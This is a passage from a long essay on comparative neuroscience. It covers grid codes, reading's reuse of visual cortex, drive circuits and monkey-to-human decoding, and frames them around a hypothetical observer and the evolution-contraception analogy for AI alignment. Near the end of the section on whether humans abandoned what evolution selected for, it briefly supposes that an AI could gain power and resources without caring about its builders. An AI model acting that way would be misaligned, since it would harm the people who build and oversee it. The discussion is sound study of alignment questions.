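Other research suggests that people organize some concepts with circuits that other mammals use to find their way. In 2005 the laboratory of May-Britt and Edvard Moser described grid cells in the rat entorhinal cortex, a region beside the hippocampus. As a rat explores a box, each grid cell fires at many places, which form a regular pattern of triangles across the floor. The patterns vary in spacing and position from cell to cell, so a group of cells together can indicate where the rat is.

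Scanners can't detect single cells, so in 2010 Christian Doeller, Caswell Barry and Neil Burgess proposed an indirect test. A grid of triangles looks the same after a turn of 60 degrees. If a person moves through a virtual landscape, activity in the entorhinal cortex might therefore rise and fall six times as the direction of travel goes through a full circle:

activity = baseline + *A* cos(6(θ − φ))

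Here θ is the direction of travel, φ is the orientation of the grid, and *A* is the strength of the effect. If φ is 10 degrees, activity should peak when the person heads at 10, 70 or 130 degrees and so on, and dip at 40, 100 and 160. Researchers estimate φ from part of the data and test the prediction on the rest. They also look for patterns that repeat four or five times in a circle, which a triangular grid should not produce.

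In 2016 Alexandra Constantinescu, Jill O'Reilly and Timothy Behrens applied this test to an abstract space. Their participants learned about cartoon birds with necks and legs of different lengths. Each bird corresponds to a point on a graph of neck length against leg length, although the participants never saw this graph. When a bird's neck and legs changed length, its point moved across the graph in a direction that depended on how much each changed. The sixfold signal appeared in the entorhinal cortex and in other areas, including the medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe.

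In 2021 Alessandro Bongioanni and colleagues reported a similar code in the medial frontal cortex of macaques choosing between unfamiliar options that differed in the size and probability of their reward. If the finding is right, this way of organizing an abstract space may be older than the human line, and an observer could have discovered it before anyone had a concept of topology.

The main doubt is whether the scanner signal comes from grid cells at all. Each cell's pattern is shifted relative to its neighbours', so some cells fire while others are silent, whichever way the person is moving. The combined activity of thousands of cells might therefore show no sixfold signal. In simulations published in 2024, Ikhwan Bin Khalid and colleagues found that the signal was easiest to explain if many grid cells also respond to direction and prefer directions that line up with the grid. Its strength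 depended considerably on the paths people took, which makes experiments harder to compare. The entorhinal cortex is also small and lies in a part of the brain where scanner images are often poor, so failing to find the signal there could mean that there is no grid code or that the data were too noisy.

Even if a grid code is real, it might not be a case of reuse. Robert Mok and Bradley Love argued in 2019 that a general mechanism for learning concepts would produce grid patterns in the special case where an animal explores a flat, even space such as a box. On this view, navigation and concept learning have always shared a mechanism, and concepts with many irregular features shouldn't produce a grid. Jungé and Dennett raised the same problem for Anderson's scans, since finding two uses doesn't tell us which came first.

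### Same area, same computation?

The main objection to all this evidence is that two tasks can share a brain area without sharing a computation. The tasks might use different neurons that lie close together, or use the same neurons in different ways. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that code and logic in their own results could turn out to be separate at a finer scale.

Overlap between areas does not answer the objection, which applies to most of the early research on mathematics and code. Amalric and Dehaene's pattern comparisons partly answer it. They make it less likely that arithmetic and topology merely use neighbouring tissue, but a similar pattern could come from something else the tasks share, such as holding symbols in mind. Liu and Bedny's study goes further, because the patterns distinguished between two algorithms within the same kind of task, both before and after the course.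 However, each cube in a scan averages over a very large number of neurons.

The drug experiments by DeWind and colleagues suggest that an observer could make a different mistake, finding the right area but misunderstanding what it does. Monkeys may well use the same computation for number and colour, in which case calling the area a number area was wrong from the start. If human mathematics inherited that computation, it could have inherited a general way of comparing things or directing attention, not anything specifically mathematical.

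Experiments in which monkeys steer a cursor with their brain activity test more directly whether learning keeps old patterns. Electrodes record from the motor cortex, and a computer converts the activity into movement by a rule the researchers choose, so they know exactly which movement each pattern produces. When they changed the rule, the monkeys adapted over a few hours by using patterns they already had for different movements. But in 2019 Emily Oby and colleagues reported that new patterns appeared when monkeys practised for several days. Steering a cursor is very different from abstract thought, but the comparison suggests that old patterns may be enough for quick learning, though not for a skill that takes years to learn, such as topology.

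## What happens to the old function when a new skill moves in?

Learning to read changes part of the visual cortex, but most studies find that the older functions nearby lose little or nothing. The clearest loss is in tissue that responds most strongly to pictures of limbs, and nobody has shown that this loss makes people worse at recognizing limbs. Mathematics and programming also draw on older circuits, but researchers have studied reading more closely, partly because a child can learn to read fairly well within two years.

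The visual word form area, a patch of cortex that responds to written words, lies in a groove on the underside of the left hemisphere, near areas that respond most strongly to faces and objects. Cognition and Culture's *In praise of neuroscience (for once)* describes a patient with epilepsy who could no longer read normally after surgeons removed this patch. The area therefore contributes to reading rather than merely being active during it.

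### What the hypothesis predicts

Dehaene and Cohen's neuronal recycling hypothesis holds that reading takes over cortex that already did something similar. If so, reading should occupy the same place in nearly everyone, and it does. Hannagan (2015) notes that the location is consistent even across fonts and senses.

In *Let's face it*, Ventura (2014) lists three reasons why this cortex suits reading. It favours the centre of the visual field, where we see the finest detail. It can recognize a shape despite changes in how it looks, as a reader must when the same word appears in different sizes. It also has fairly direct connections to the language areas.

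Existing connections may matter most in determining where a new skill develops. In 2016 Zeynep Saygin and colleagues reported that children's brain connections at age five, before they learned to read, predicted where the word area would appear by age eight. In *The VWFA Is the Home of Orthographic Learning* (2019), Martin, Durisko and colleagues taught people an alphabet in which pictures of houses stood for the sounds of English. Houses normally activate a different part of visual cortex, but the learning took place in the word area. However, these people could already read English, so their word area was already used for reading.

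The hypothesis also predicts that the old function leaves traces in how people learn the new one. Monkeys and people readily treat mirror images as the same object, so they can recognize a cup whichever way its handle points. This habit causes trouble in reading, because children often confuse "b" and "d", which are mirror images.

Learning to read slightly weakens an older ability, recognizing mirror images as the same thing. In 2014 Felipe Pegado and colleagues asked adults to judge quickly whether two items were the same, counting mirror images as the same. Readers had trouble with the mirrored pairs, even when the items were pictures, but people who had never learned to read did not.

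The most disputed prediction is that words compete with older categories, such as faces, for the same brain tissue. If they do, learning to read should weaken responses to those categories and might even make people worse at recognizing them.

### Adults who never learned to read

In *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language*, Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues (2010) scanned 63 adults in Portugal and Brazil. Ten could not read, 22 had learned as adults, and 31 had gone to school as children. Including the adult learners let the researchers separate the effects of reading from those of schooling in general.

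The word area responded more strongly to strings of letters in people who read better, and reading skill accounted for nearly half of the variation in this response between people. People who had learned to read as adults also showed the response, so it doesn't require childhood schooling, although some of them used a wider set of areas on both sides of the brain.

The evidence for competition was weaker. Across all 63 people, the response to faces in the word area fell only slightly with reading skill, and the trend could have been chance (p = 0.09). The difference was clearer when the researchers compared the 10 non-readers with 11 readers from similar social backgrounds (p = 0.003). But the peak response to faces in this part of the brain was the same whether or not people could read, and only the tissue further from that peak responded less to faces in better readers. The reduction was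 mainly in people who had learned to read as children.

Other responses grew with literacy. Visual areas at the back of the brain responded more strongly to almost every kind of picture in readers than in non-readers, and a region that processes speech sounds responded about twice as strongly to spoken sentences.

Dehaene and colleagues suggested that learning to read might impair face perception, but they didn't test how well anyone recognized faces. They also compared different people at one point in time, so they couldn't show what a reader's word area did before that person learned to read.

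### The same children, before and after

*The emergence of the visual word form* (Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene, 2018) reports a study of ten French children who, at the start, were about six and could read few or no words. The researchers scanned each child six times, roughly every two months from the summer before school to the end of the first school year, and scanned eight of them again a year later. During the scans, the children looked at words, numbers, tools, houses, faces and bodies while watching for the cartoon character Waldo, a task that kept them attentive without requiring them to read.

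A preference for words appeared within two to four months of starting school. The researchers picked out the small cubes of cortex that preferred words in the last scans and checked what the same cubes had responded to earlier. The cubes had responded most to tools, somewhat to bodies, and hardly at all to faces. They kept their response to tools as they gained a stronger one to words. The areas for faces, houses, bodies and tools neither shrank nor moved.

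This seems to contradict the 2010 study, but Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues have a good explanation. They suggest that some patches of a six-year-old's visual cortex have already specialized and others have not. If the child goes to school, some of the unspecialized patches come to respond to words; otherwise, the neighbouring face and tool patches gradually spread into them. An adult reader would then respond less to faces there than an adult non-reader because the reader's face areas expanded less on that side, not because they lost any tissue.

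One of their findings fits this well. As the children's reading speed rose, so did the response to faces in the right hemisphere, as if face responses were expanding where word responses had not developed. But the study included no unschooled children, so the researchers did not observe whether face patches spread in the absence of reading. It is also uncertain how "unspecialized" the original tissue was, because by the researchers' own measure, the cubes that later responded to words were not significantly less specialized than the rest of the region.

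Nordt, Gomez and colleagues (2020), in *Cortical recycling in high-level visual cortex during childhood development*, followed more children for longer. They collected 128 scans from 29 children, aged five to 12 at the start, over up to five years. The ten kinds of picture they used included limbs as well as headless bodies.

The volume of cortex on the left side that preferred words roughly doubled, from about 500 cubic millimetres at ages five to nine to about 1,000 at ages 13 to 17. Face areas also grew. Over the same period, the volume that preferred limbs fell by about half, while the volume that preferred bodies hardly changed. In younger children, the tissue that would later join the word area preferred limbs, but by the teenage years it no longer did. That tissue had never preferred faces, so this study is also evidence against the idea that words take over face areas.

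Marisa Nordt told Stanford News (2021) that the loss of limb-selective tissue challenged the theory that new areas form on uncommitted cortex. The result is the best evidence for recycling in the strict sense, in which tissue loses one preference and acquires another.

### A lost preference can hide an unchanged response

A cube of cortex can stop preferring limbs without responding to them any less. Suppose that in a six-year-old its response strength is 1.0 for limbs and 0.8 for words. If the response to words rises to 1.8 by age 14 and the response to limbs stays at 1.0, the cube now prefers words.

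Nordt and colleagues found roughly this in the growing part of the word area, where the response to words rose but the response to limbs did not clearly fall. The loss was clearest in the shrinking limb area next to it, where the response to limbs fell and the response to adult faces rose. The preference for limbs gave way to words in some children and to faces in others.

Reading may not have caused all of this. Toddlers spend a lot of time looking at hands, and Nordt and colleagues suggest that the visual cortex adjusts as children start to pay more attention to faces and words. A follow-up, *Limb-selective regions in the lateral temporal lobe shrink from childhood to adulthood*, reports that limb areas shrink in another part of the brain too. It cites eye-tracking studies in which children looked more at hands than adults did, and adults looked more at text. Limb tissue could shrink simply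 because people look at limbs less as they grow up. But this wouldn't explain why it shrinks more on the left, where the word area develops.

The two studies of children also conflict less than they appear to. *Individual variation in the functional lateralization of human ventral temporal cortex* points out that Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues didn't show their children any limbs, so they could not have seen a preference for limbs disappear. The weak preference for tools they found may be related to a preference for limbs, because in 2012 Stefania Bracci and colleagues reported that hands and tools activate closely overlapping tissue in a nearby area on the left side of the brain. Dehaene-Lambertz's study also ended when the children were about eight, whereas Nordt's continued into the teenage years.

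### Do readers get worse at anything?

Larger studies of adults have not confirmed that learning to read weakens the brain's response to faces. In *Learning to read recycles visual cortical networks without destruction*, Hervais-Adelman, Kumar and colleagues (2019) scanned more than 90 people in northern India, ranging from illiterate to highly literate. They found no reduction in readers' responses to other kinds of picture. According to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Learning to read boosts the visual brain*, readers' areas for faces, houses and tools were the same size and in the same places as in non-readers. Text and faces also produced more similar activity in readers than in non-readers, which suggests that the two share some machinery.

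This is hard to reconcile with the reduced response to faces in the 2010 study. That effect was small, and the best evidence for it came from comparing 10 people with 11 others, so the larger study deserves more weight. The difference between the results could also be real if the people in the two studies had learned to read at different ages or read with different fluency.

The most important measure of the old function is how well people can still perform it. In *Does Neuronal Recycling Result in Destructive Competition?*, Jeroen van Paridon and colleagues tested 97 people from the same social background, some of whom read well, some poorly and some not at all. Better readers tended to be better at recognizing objects, even after the researchers adjusted for general cognitive ability and familiarity with taking tests. This doesn't prove that reading improves recognition, because people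 who recognize objects well might find it easier to learn to read. But it is the opposite of what we'd expect if reading seriously damaged the older skill.

Results like this could be true even if words do take space from other categories, because a skill can survive when its tissue shrinks or shifts. If face areas expand in the right hemisphere when words block them in the left, people could recognize faces as well as before. Competition may matter more when a displaced function can't move elsewhere. *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex* (Yeatman, McCloy and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that words and faces competed in the left hemisphere after surgeons had removed visual cortex from the right.

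Yeatman's team also ran a randomized trial, the best way to separate the effects of reading from everything else that happens when a child starts school. They assigned 48 five-year-olds to 30 hours of teaching in either letters or spoken language over two weeks. Before and after, they measured the children's brain responses to words, faces and cars with magnetoencephalography, which detects the magnetic fields that active neurons produce.

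The two kinds of teaching changed the word area differently, but not in the way the hypothesis predicts. Most of the difference came from an unexpected fall in the response to words among the children who had studied spoken language. Among the children who had studied letters, those with a larger rise in response to words also tended to have a larger rise in response to faces (a correlation of 0.48), whereas competition should have produced a negative correlation.

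However, a child who was more alert in the second session might have responded more to everything, which alone would produce a positive correlation. Two weeks was also too short for the children to develop a clear preference for words. The trial makes rapid competition less likely, but it can't rule out the slower kind that Nordt and colleagues observed over several years.

### Letters in a monkey's visual cortex

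Macaques are a good test of whether older cortex can already do something close to what reading needs, because they have no reason to know anything about spelling. In 2020, Rishi Rajalingham and colleagues showed letters, English words and meaningless letter strings to macaques that had no training with them. The team recorded from hundreds of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, which recognizes objects and is the monkey brain's closest match to the region around the human word area.

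The researchers then trained a simple program to classify the strings using a weighted sum of the neurons' activity. AI researchers use the same basic approach in linear probes. The program could tell words from nonwords about as well as baboons that Jonathan Grainger and colleagues had trained on a similar task in 2012. It did worse with signals from an earlier stage of the visual system.

The macaques could not tell a word from a nonword, and the program learned the difference only because the researchers supplied the right answers. But the information it needed was already in the neurons' activity. A brain learning to read could use this activity without first building a new way to represent shapes.

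In 2021 Thomas Hannagan and colleagues, including Dehaene and Cohen, tested whether recycling could work in an artificial neural network. They first trained the network to recognize objects in pictures, then to recognize written words in different sizes, fonts and cases. A small set of its units came to respond mainly to words. Many of these units were sensitive to a particular letter at a particular distance from the start or end of the word. When the researchers disabled the word units, the network became worse specifically at reading, much like the patient who lost the word area.

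The network behaved most like a human brain when the researchers gave some of its units better connections to the outputs for words. This agrees with Saygin's finding that wiring comes first. Because the network is a model of the hypothesis, it shows that an object-recognition system can learn to read this way, but not that children's brains do. Artificial networks can forget old skills as they learn new ones.

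### An old map of a reader's brain

All of these changes happen within one lifetime. Learning can only use the cortex a child already has, whereas evolution can also enlarge an area or copy a pathway. Reading therefore shows that a new skill can move into old cortex with little damage, but we can't infer from it whether language did the same in our ancestors.

It does illustrate how a map can go out of date. Suppose Soares's observer mapped a five-year-old's visual cortex and came back when the child was 15. The map would still lead to the right patch, and its description of the patch as recognizing detailed shapes near the centre of the visual field would still be broadly correct. But the patch would be labelled as responding mostly to tools or limbs. An observer who relied on that label would think the teenager was looking at a hand when the teenager was reading a book.

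Some of the observer's old detectors might still work. Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues found that, before the children could read, tools produced a recognizable pattern of activity in the area that would later respond to words, and that this pattern stayed stable as they learned to read. A detector for that pattern could still identify tools, but it would miss words. To detect words, the observer would need new labeled examples, but Rajalingham's results suggest that a very simple detector could be enough.

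## Did the circuits that set human goals change?

The main circuits for hunger, sex, fear and reward lie mostly below the cortex, and other mammals have recognizable counterparts. Researchers have found some differences in the cells and chemistry of the human reward system, but nobody has shown how those differences affect behaviour. An observer who could read these circuits in an ape could therefore probably read them in a person too, and tell when that person was hungry or sexually motivated. Predicting what the person would do about it is much harder. The standard example is contraception, which lets people act on a sexual drive without reproducing.

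### Hunger and sex

The hypothalamus, which sits at the base of the brain and weighs about four grams, regulates body temperature, thirst, sleep and appetite, and helps control sex, parenting and responses to stress. Its best-understood circuit controls hunger. Fat cells release the hormone leptin, which excites neurons that reduce appetite and inhibits others that increase it. In 2011 Yexica Aponte and colleagues switched on the appetite-increasing neurons in well-fed mice, which began eating voraciously within minutes. Genetic faults in this pathway cause severe obesity in humans, mice and many other vertebrates.

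Tadross, Steuernagel and colleagues (2025), in *A comprehensive spatio-cellular map of the human hypothalamus*, analysed 433,369 cells from 11 donors. They used software to group cells with similar gene activity, then looked for matching groups in mice. Of 413 groups of human neurons, 131 had no match. This is partly because the human and mouse samples covered somewhat different areas, but even in a middle region that both covered well, 30 of 91 human groups had no match.

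Human and mouse hunger neurons matched, although one appetite-reducing type matched only weakly. The clearest difference was in their receptors, the molecules that let a cell respond to a chemical signal. In humans, the main appetite-reducing neurons have both the leptin receptor and the receptor that the weight-loss drug semaglutide (Ozempic) acts on, whereas in mice these receptors are on separate groups of neurons. Someone who knew only the mouse circuit would recognize the human one but could be wrong about which cells respond to which signals.

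The mouse line split from ours roughly 90 million years ago, and a difference could have appeared at any time since. To find out what changed after our line separated from the chimpanzees', researchers would need an equally detailed map of the chimpanzee hypothalamus.

The evidence on sexual motivation is less detailed. In 1978 James Slimp, Benjamin Hart and Robert Goy damaged the medial preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus, in male macaques. The monkeys largely stopped mating with females but continued to masturbate, so this area clearly isn't the only source of sexual motivation. It also matters for mating in rats, so its role is probably old. In men, drugs that interrupt the chain of hormones from the hypothalamus to the testes reduce sexual desire.

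### Fear and reward

Fear depends partly on the amygdala, a cluster of cell groups in each temporal lobe. Monkeys with a damaged amygdala will reach past a snake for food. In 2011 Justin Feinstein and colleagues took a woman who had lost both amygdalae to disease to an exotic pet shop, where she handled a snake with curiosity even though she had always said she hated them. Two years later, she panicked when the researchers had her inhale air rich in carbon dioxide. Some kinds of fear therefore don't need the amygdala, and an observer who watched only the amygdala would miss them.

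The reward system relies on neurons in the midbrain, at the top of the brainstem, that release the chemical dopamine. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded from these neurons in monkeys as the animals received drops of juice. The neurons fired when juice came unexpectedly. Once the monkeys had learned that a light predicted the juice, the neurons fired at the light instead, and they went quiet if the juice failed to arrive. Their activity roughly follows a simple rule:

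prediction error = reward received − reward expected

If an animal expects two drops and gets five, the error is +3, and the animal becomes more likely to repeat what it just did. If it gets none, the error is −2.

In 2009 Kareem Zaghloul and colleagues recorded neurons in the same part of the brain in people who played a card game for imaginary money during surgery for Parkinson's disease. The neurons fired more after unexpected wins than after unexpected losses. The signal appears to work the same way in humans and monkeys, even though monkeys don't value money.

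### What is different about the human striatum?

Much of the midbrain's dopamine goes to the striatum, the part of the basal ganglia that receives most of their input and helps animals form habits and choose actions. *A Community Standard Multispecies Cell Atlas of the Basal Ganglia* (2026) reports that humans, macaques, marmosets and mice share its major classes of neurons. The best evidence for a specifically human change comes from Sousa, Zhu and colleagues' *Molecular and Cellular Reorganization of Neural Circuits in the Human Lineage* (2017). They measured gene activity in 16 brain regions of six humans, five chimpanzees and five macaques, and found the most genes with distinctively human activity in the striatum. Two of these genes, which code for enzymes that make dopamine, were more active in humans.

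The researchers then counted cells containing one of these enzymes in 45 brains from nine primate species. The cells are interneurons, which connect only to nearby neurons. Humans had more of them in the striatum than any other species.

In the cortex, humans, orangutans and all the monkeys had these interneurons, but chimpanzees, bonobos and gorillas did not. One explanation is that the common ancestor of humans and the African apes lost the cells and the human line regained them. Another is that the gorilla and chimpanzee lines lost them separately and humans kept them. Sousa and colleagues think the second is less likely, but each explanation requires two changes, so counting changes doesn't favour either. Or the three African apes may have the cells but not produce the enzyme in them.

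The role of the extra cells in the striatum is unclear. Human interneurons of this type can make dopamine in a dish, but they are rare, and most of the dopamine in the striatum comes from the midbrain. Genes for three dopamine receptors were less active in the human striatum than in that of the other species. More dopamine with fewer receptors could strengthen the signal, weaken it or leave it much the same.

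Raghanti, Edler and colleagues (2018) make a much bolder claim in *A neurochemical hypothesis for the origin of hominids*. They found that the human striatum has more dopamine, serotonin and neuropeptide Y than that of other primates, and less acetylcholine. They argue that this mixture makes people more sensitive to social cues and more inclined to conform and cooperate. They propose that an early form of it appeared near the start of the human line, encouraged monogamy and later helped language evolve. Kent State University's *Dramatic Change in Brain Chemistry May Have Initiated Human Evolution* connects the idea with *Ardipithecus*, a probable early relative of humans from about 4.4 million years ago, whose males had small canine teeth and may have been less aggressive.

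The chemical differences have been measured, but the rest of the story is conjecture. Fossils don't preserve neurotransmitters, so the human mixture could have appeared at any point in the last six million years or more. Small canines are at best evidence about aggression. Nobody has given an ape the human mixture to see whether it becomes more sociable.

*Comparative analysis of the cellular landscape in mammalian striatum* (Buyukkahraman, Caglayan and colleagues, 2026) partly supports the chemical evidence. It reports a trend towards fewer acetylcholine-producing interneurons in humans, which fits the lower acetylcholine. It found no clear differences among primates in how common each cell type was. This may not contradict Sousa's count, because the primate cells with the dopamine enzyme seem to belong mostly to a larger class, and counting by class could miss them. The human-specific changes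 in gene activity were most numerous in the spiny projection neurons, the striatum's main cells, which carry its output.

Another supposed novelty, a type of striatal interneuron found in primates, has turned out to be older than primates. Krienen, Goldman and colleagues (2020), in *Innovations present in the primate interneuron repertoire*, could not find it in mice or ferrets. It looked like a major invention because it makes up about 30% of primate striatal interneurons. But Corrigan, DeBerardine and colleagues (2024), a team that included Krienen, found the type in developing pigs and ferrets (*Conservation, alteration, and redistribution of mammalian striatal interneurons*). They also found its mouse counterpart, which researchers had overlooked because most of the mouse cells had stopped using the marker gene. In an atlas of four million mouse brain cells, only 51 of 3,586 striatal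 interneurons still used it.

Buyukkahraman's team found the cells in bats too. Primates have many more of them than the other mammals studied, so an old population of cells seems to have grown larger in primates. That growth can't explain how humans came to differ from apes, because marmosets and macaques have plenty of these cells.

Small changes can still have large effects, as the voles with extra hormone receptors showed. A map of cell types could look almost identical in two species that want different things. The human differences in dopamine might therefore matter a great deal, but researchers would need to change one of them in a living animal and observe the animal's behavior to find out.

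### A part that learns and a part that steers

In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, a series of posts from 2022, Steven Byrnes proposes that the brain has two subsystems. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala, hippocampus and cerebellum, and makes up about 96% of the brain by volume. He thinks it starts life with almost no useful knowledge and learns from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains the innate drives.

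When a child tastes cake for the first time, sensors on the tongue detect sugar, and the steering subsystem, which also tracks how hungry the child is, sends out a reward signal. The learning subsystem then adjusts so that the child is more likely to repeat whatever led to the cake. Parts of the learning subsystem also learn to predict the steering subsystem's reactions, so the thought of cake becomes attractive without the genes having to specify what a cake is.

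Several findings support this kind of division. In 1973 Jacob Steiner reported that newborns relax their faces at sweet tastes and grimace at bitter ones, and that babies born without most of their forebrain do the same. Rats that lose their cortex soon after birth still eat, drink and play-fight. The rewired ferrets and the language responses in blind people's visual cortex also suggest that much of what cortex does depends on its input.

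A 2013 experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge shows that a drive can change the value of something already learned. Rats learned that a lever signalled a squirt of disgustingly salty water into their mouths, and they avoided the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats crave salt for the first time in their lives. The next time the lever appeared, the rats rushed over and nibbled it, although they had never tasted the salty water while craving salt. They had learned nothing new about the lever, but their bodies now needed salt.

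The boundary between the two systems is less clear than the theory suggests. In 2014 Cory Root and colleagues silenced part of the amygdala in mice and disrupted their inborn attraction to some smells and avoidance of others. Byrnes places that part of the brain in the learning subsystem, yet it seems to contain an innate response. The cortex also inherits more structure than "learning from scratch" might suggest, since chemical signals help to pattern the prefrontal cortex. Byrnes accepts that genes set up the cortex's layout and large-scale wiring, so this objection is mainly about how much that layout determines what the cortex can learn.

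The theory has a more serious gap in explaining social drives. The tongue can detect sugar, but no sense organ detects being admired or letting down a friend. To reward or punish these experiences, the steering subsystem would need access to concepts that the learning subsystem builds differently in each person. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes says that people's most cherished values ultimately come from such social instincts, but he only sketches how they might work. The theory is therefore more convincing about hunger and pain than about the motives that would matter most for understanding a person.

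(People sometimes confuse the theory with the "triune brain", an old and discredited idea in which evolution added a rational human brain on top of an emotional mammal brain and an instinctive reptile one. Byrnes rejects that idea, and in his theory other vertebrates have both subsystems.)

If he is roughly right, the human changes in the striatum probably affect how people learn from rewards more than what they find rewarding. An observer's description of the drives could then stay accurate while the rest of the mind changed enormously.

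### What could an observer have predicted about contraception?

Byrnes retells Soares's birth-control example with a fictional designer named Ev, who builds humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to spread their genes. Ev gives them drives such as hunger and a liking for sweet food, tests them in Africa, and returns in 2025. Humans still have all those drives, but they now also have ice cream, video games and hormonal birth control, which Ev never expected.

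Suppose Soares's observer has built a detector that reliably reads sexual motivation in an ape. The observer might want three things from it.

The detector should also work for detecting whether the drive is active in a human. Nobody has tried to transfer such a detector, but the shared anatomy and hormones make it plausible that one would work, perhaps after some adjustment. It would give much the same reading for a couple using a condom as for a couple trying to have a baby.

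It is harder to know what the drive attaches to, because experience shapes the attachment. In 1998 Tod Kippin and colleagues let male rats mate with females that smelled of almond, and the males later preferred almond-scented partners. A human may respond to a photograph or a voice on the telephone. To know what someone desires, the observer would have to read what that person had learned, and much of that is in the cortex.

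The sex drive alone isn't enough to predict what people will do with it. A couple uses contraception because they know that sex causes pregnancy, would rather not have a baby now, and have a method available. Bonobos also have plenty of sex that can't lead to conception, but arranging it on purpose is new in humans. Condom-like devices are at least 5,000 years old, according to Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), but reliable and cheap methods are recent. The world's fertility rate has fallen from about five children per woman in the early 1960s, when the contraceptive pill was new, to about 2.3, although contraception is only one of the reasons.

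A careful observer could still have predicted that if the ape had drives for sex and infant care but did not value the number of its descendants, those descendants might well separate sex from reproduction once they knew how. The observer could have inferred from the drives that nothing in the animal was likely to prevent this, though not when or how it would happen.

Byrnes considers the similar objection that many of Ev's surprises were easy to foresee and that AI programmers could do better. He hopes so, but points out that the surprises look obvious partly because we already know about them. An AI that invents technology will also have options that its makers never considered. Byrnes can introspect and has seen a great deal of human behaviour, yet he is "radically uncertain about what future humanity will be like". Even an accurate reading of a mind's present goals doesn't let us predict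 what it will do after it has learned much more.

People take Ozempic to weaken hunger itself, whereas contraception leaves the sex drive alone and removes one of its consequences. Tadross and colleagues note that semaglutide, the drug in Ozempic, probably works partly through the appetite-reducing neurons in the hypothalamus. A hunger detector there might correctly show that the person was less hungry, but the observer would have been wrong to assume that the drive would stay as evolution had set it.

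### Have humans abandoned what evolution selected for?

Cannell thinks the example supports the opposite conclusion. There are about eight billion humans and only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, so humans are an enormous evolutionary success by population. If intelligence tended to make species stop reproducing, Cannell argues, we might expect to find ruins left by intelligent dinosaurs that had died out this way. Many people also want children for their own sake, and the old nobility's obsession with bloodlines looks like a conscious effort to spread their genes. On this view, Soares criticizes one detail of evolution's design and ignores how successfully humans have reproduced.

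In the comments, a reader called TekhneMakre replied that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not large populations. Such genes can spread even if the species suffers. Suppose each couple needs two surviving children to replace itself, and a new gene gives its carriers 2.2 while everyone else has 2.0. Suppose also that every copy slightly harms the whole population, so that couples have only 1.8 once everyone carries the gene. Carriers always have more children than others, so the gene spreads until the population starts to shrink. Measured by the relative spread of their genes, people who could have more children and choose not to are failing, however many humans there are.

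Cannell answered that selection also acts on groups and species, which would eventually disfavor such a gene, and that humans score well on any reasonable measure. The first point is true, but selection between groups is usually much weaker than selection within them. The second assumes what the two sides disagree about. TekhneMakre objected that treating whatever evolution produced as the goal makes misalignment impossible by definition.

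Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, has also questioned whether humans have stopped pursuing what natural selection favors. In Byrnes's summary of Grace and Cannell's case, humans have not gone extinct, most people still want some children, and our descendants may one day settle the universe. He replies that nobody can answer the question, because evolution has no intentions. If future humans replaced their DNA with a different molecule that resisted cancer, that would be a success if the goal was to spread genetic information of any kind, but a failure if the goal was to spread DNA. Still, he thinks it's clear that people do not explicitly want to spread their genes, because if they did, they would bid their life savings for the chance to be a sperm donor.

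Nobody in this dispute denies that people still have the old drives or that they use birth control. They disagree about how to count the result. Cannell's count is less reassuring about AI than it first appears, because surviving and gaining resources help with almost any goal. A species could become numerous and powerful without caring about its genes, and an AI could do the same without caring about the people who built it.

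## How well does knowledge of monkey brains carry over to human brains?

Knowledge of monkey brains has carried over well to human vision and movement, but it has helped much less with language. Neuroscientists who study macaques and then look at people are in roughly the position of Soares's observer, so their results give some evidence about whether that observer would fail. Vinken, Sharma and Livingstone (2025) point out in *Mapping macaque to human cortex with natural scene responses* that much of what scientists believe about human vision comes indirectly from electrodes in macaques.

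In *How good is the macaque monkey model of the human brain?*, Passingham (2009) recommends checking each inference from monkeys to people where possible. Researchers can scan both species and compare their brain activity. If the results agree, researchers can use recordings from single neurons in monkeys to suggest how the corresponding human brain area works.

Three kinds of knowledge might carry over:

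- **A method**, such as a way to record from neurons or to turn their activity into movement.
- **A finding** about how the brain codes something, for example that certain neurons respond to the direction of a movement.
- **A fitted decoder**, meaning a program that researchers have already adjusted to read one brain and could try on another.

The observer would most like to keep the fitted decoder, because it could read the new brain immediately, but the decoder is also the hardest thing to transfer.

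### Do monkeys and people sort pictures the same way?

A decoder that depends on particular neurons can't simply be transferred to another brain. Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008) show in *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey* that neurons can't match one to one even within a species, because individuals have different numbers of them.

Representational similarity analysis compares activity patterns within each brain before comparing the two brains. Researchers show a monkey several pictures and record the pattern of activity each one produces in a brain region. For every pair of pictures, they calculate 1 minus the correlation between the two patterns. The result is 0 if the patterns have the same shape, 1 if they are unrelated and 2 if they are opposite. They repeat this with a person, using the same pictures, and compare the two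 sets of numbers.

Here is an invented example with three pictures:

| Pair of pictures | Difference in the monkey | Difference in the person |
|---|---|---|
| Cat's face and dog's face | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Cat's face and hammer | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Dog's face and hammer | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The two columns have a correlation of almost exactly 1. Both brains treat the faces as similar and the hammer as different, even though we haven't matched any neurons between them.

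Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed 92 pictures to two macaques and four people. They recorded from 674 neurons in the macaques' inferior temporal cortex and scanned the corresponding region in the people. For each of the 4,186 possible pairs of pictures, they measured how differently the region responded to the two pictures. The correlation between the species on this measure was 0.49, which is impressive given that the macaque data came from electrodes, the human data came from blood oxygen, and both were noisy. In both species, the main division was between animate and inanimate things, with faces and bodies forming separate groups among the animate ones.

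Human and monkey responses also matched on finer differences within some categories. Among pictures of humans, including bodies and body parts, the correlation was 0.66. But among the 12 human faces it was about zero (−0.05), and the human region distinguished those faces more sharply than the monkey region did. Twelve faces make only 66 pairs, so the experiment could have missed a modest correlation. Still, someone who knew only the monkey's code might be able to tell that a person was looking at a face, but not whose face it was.

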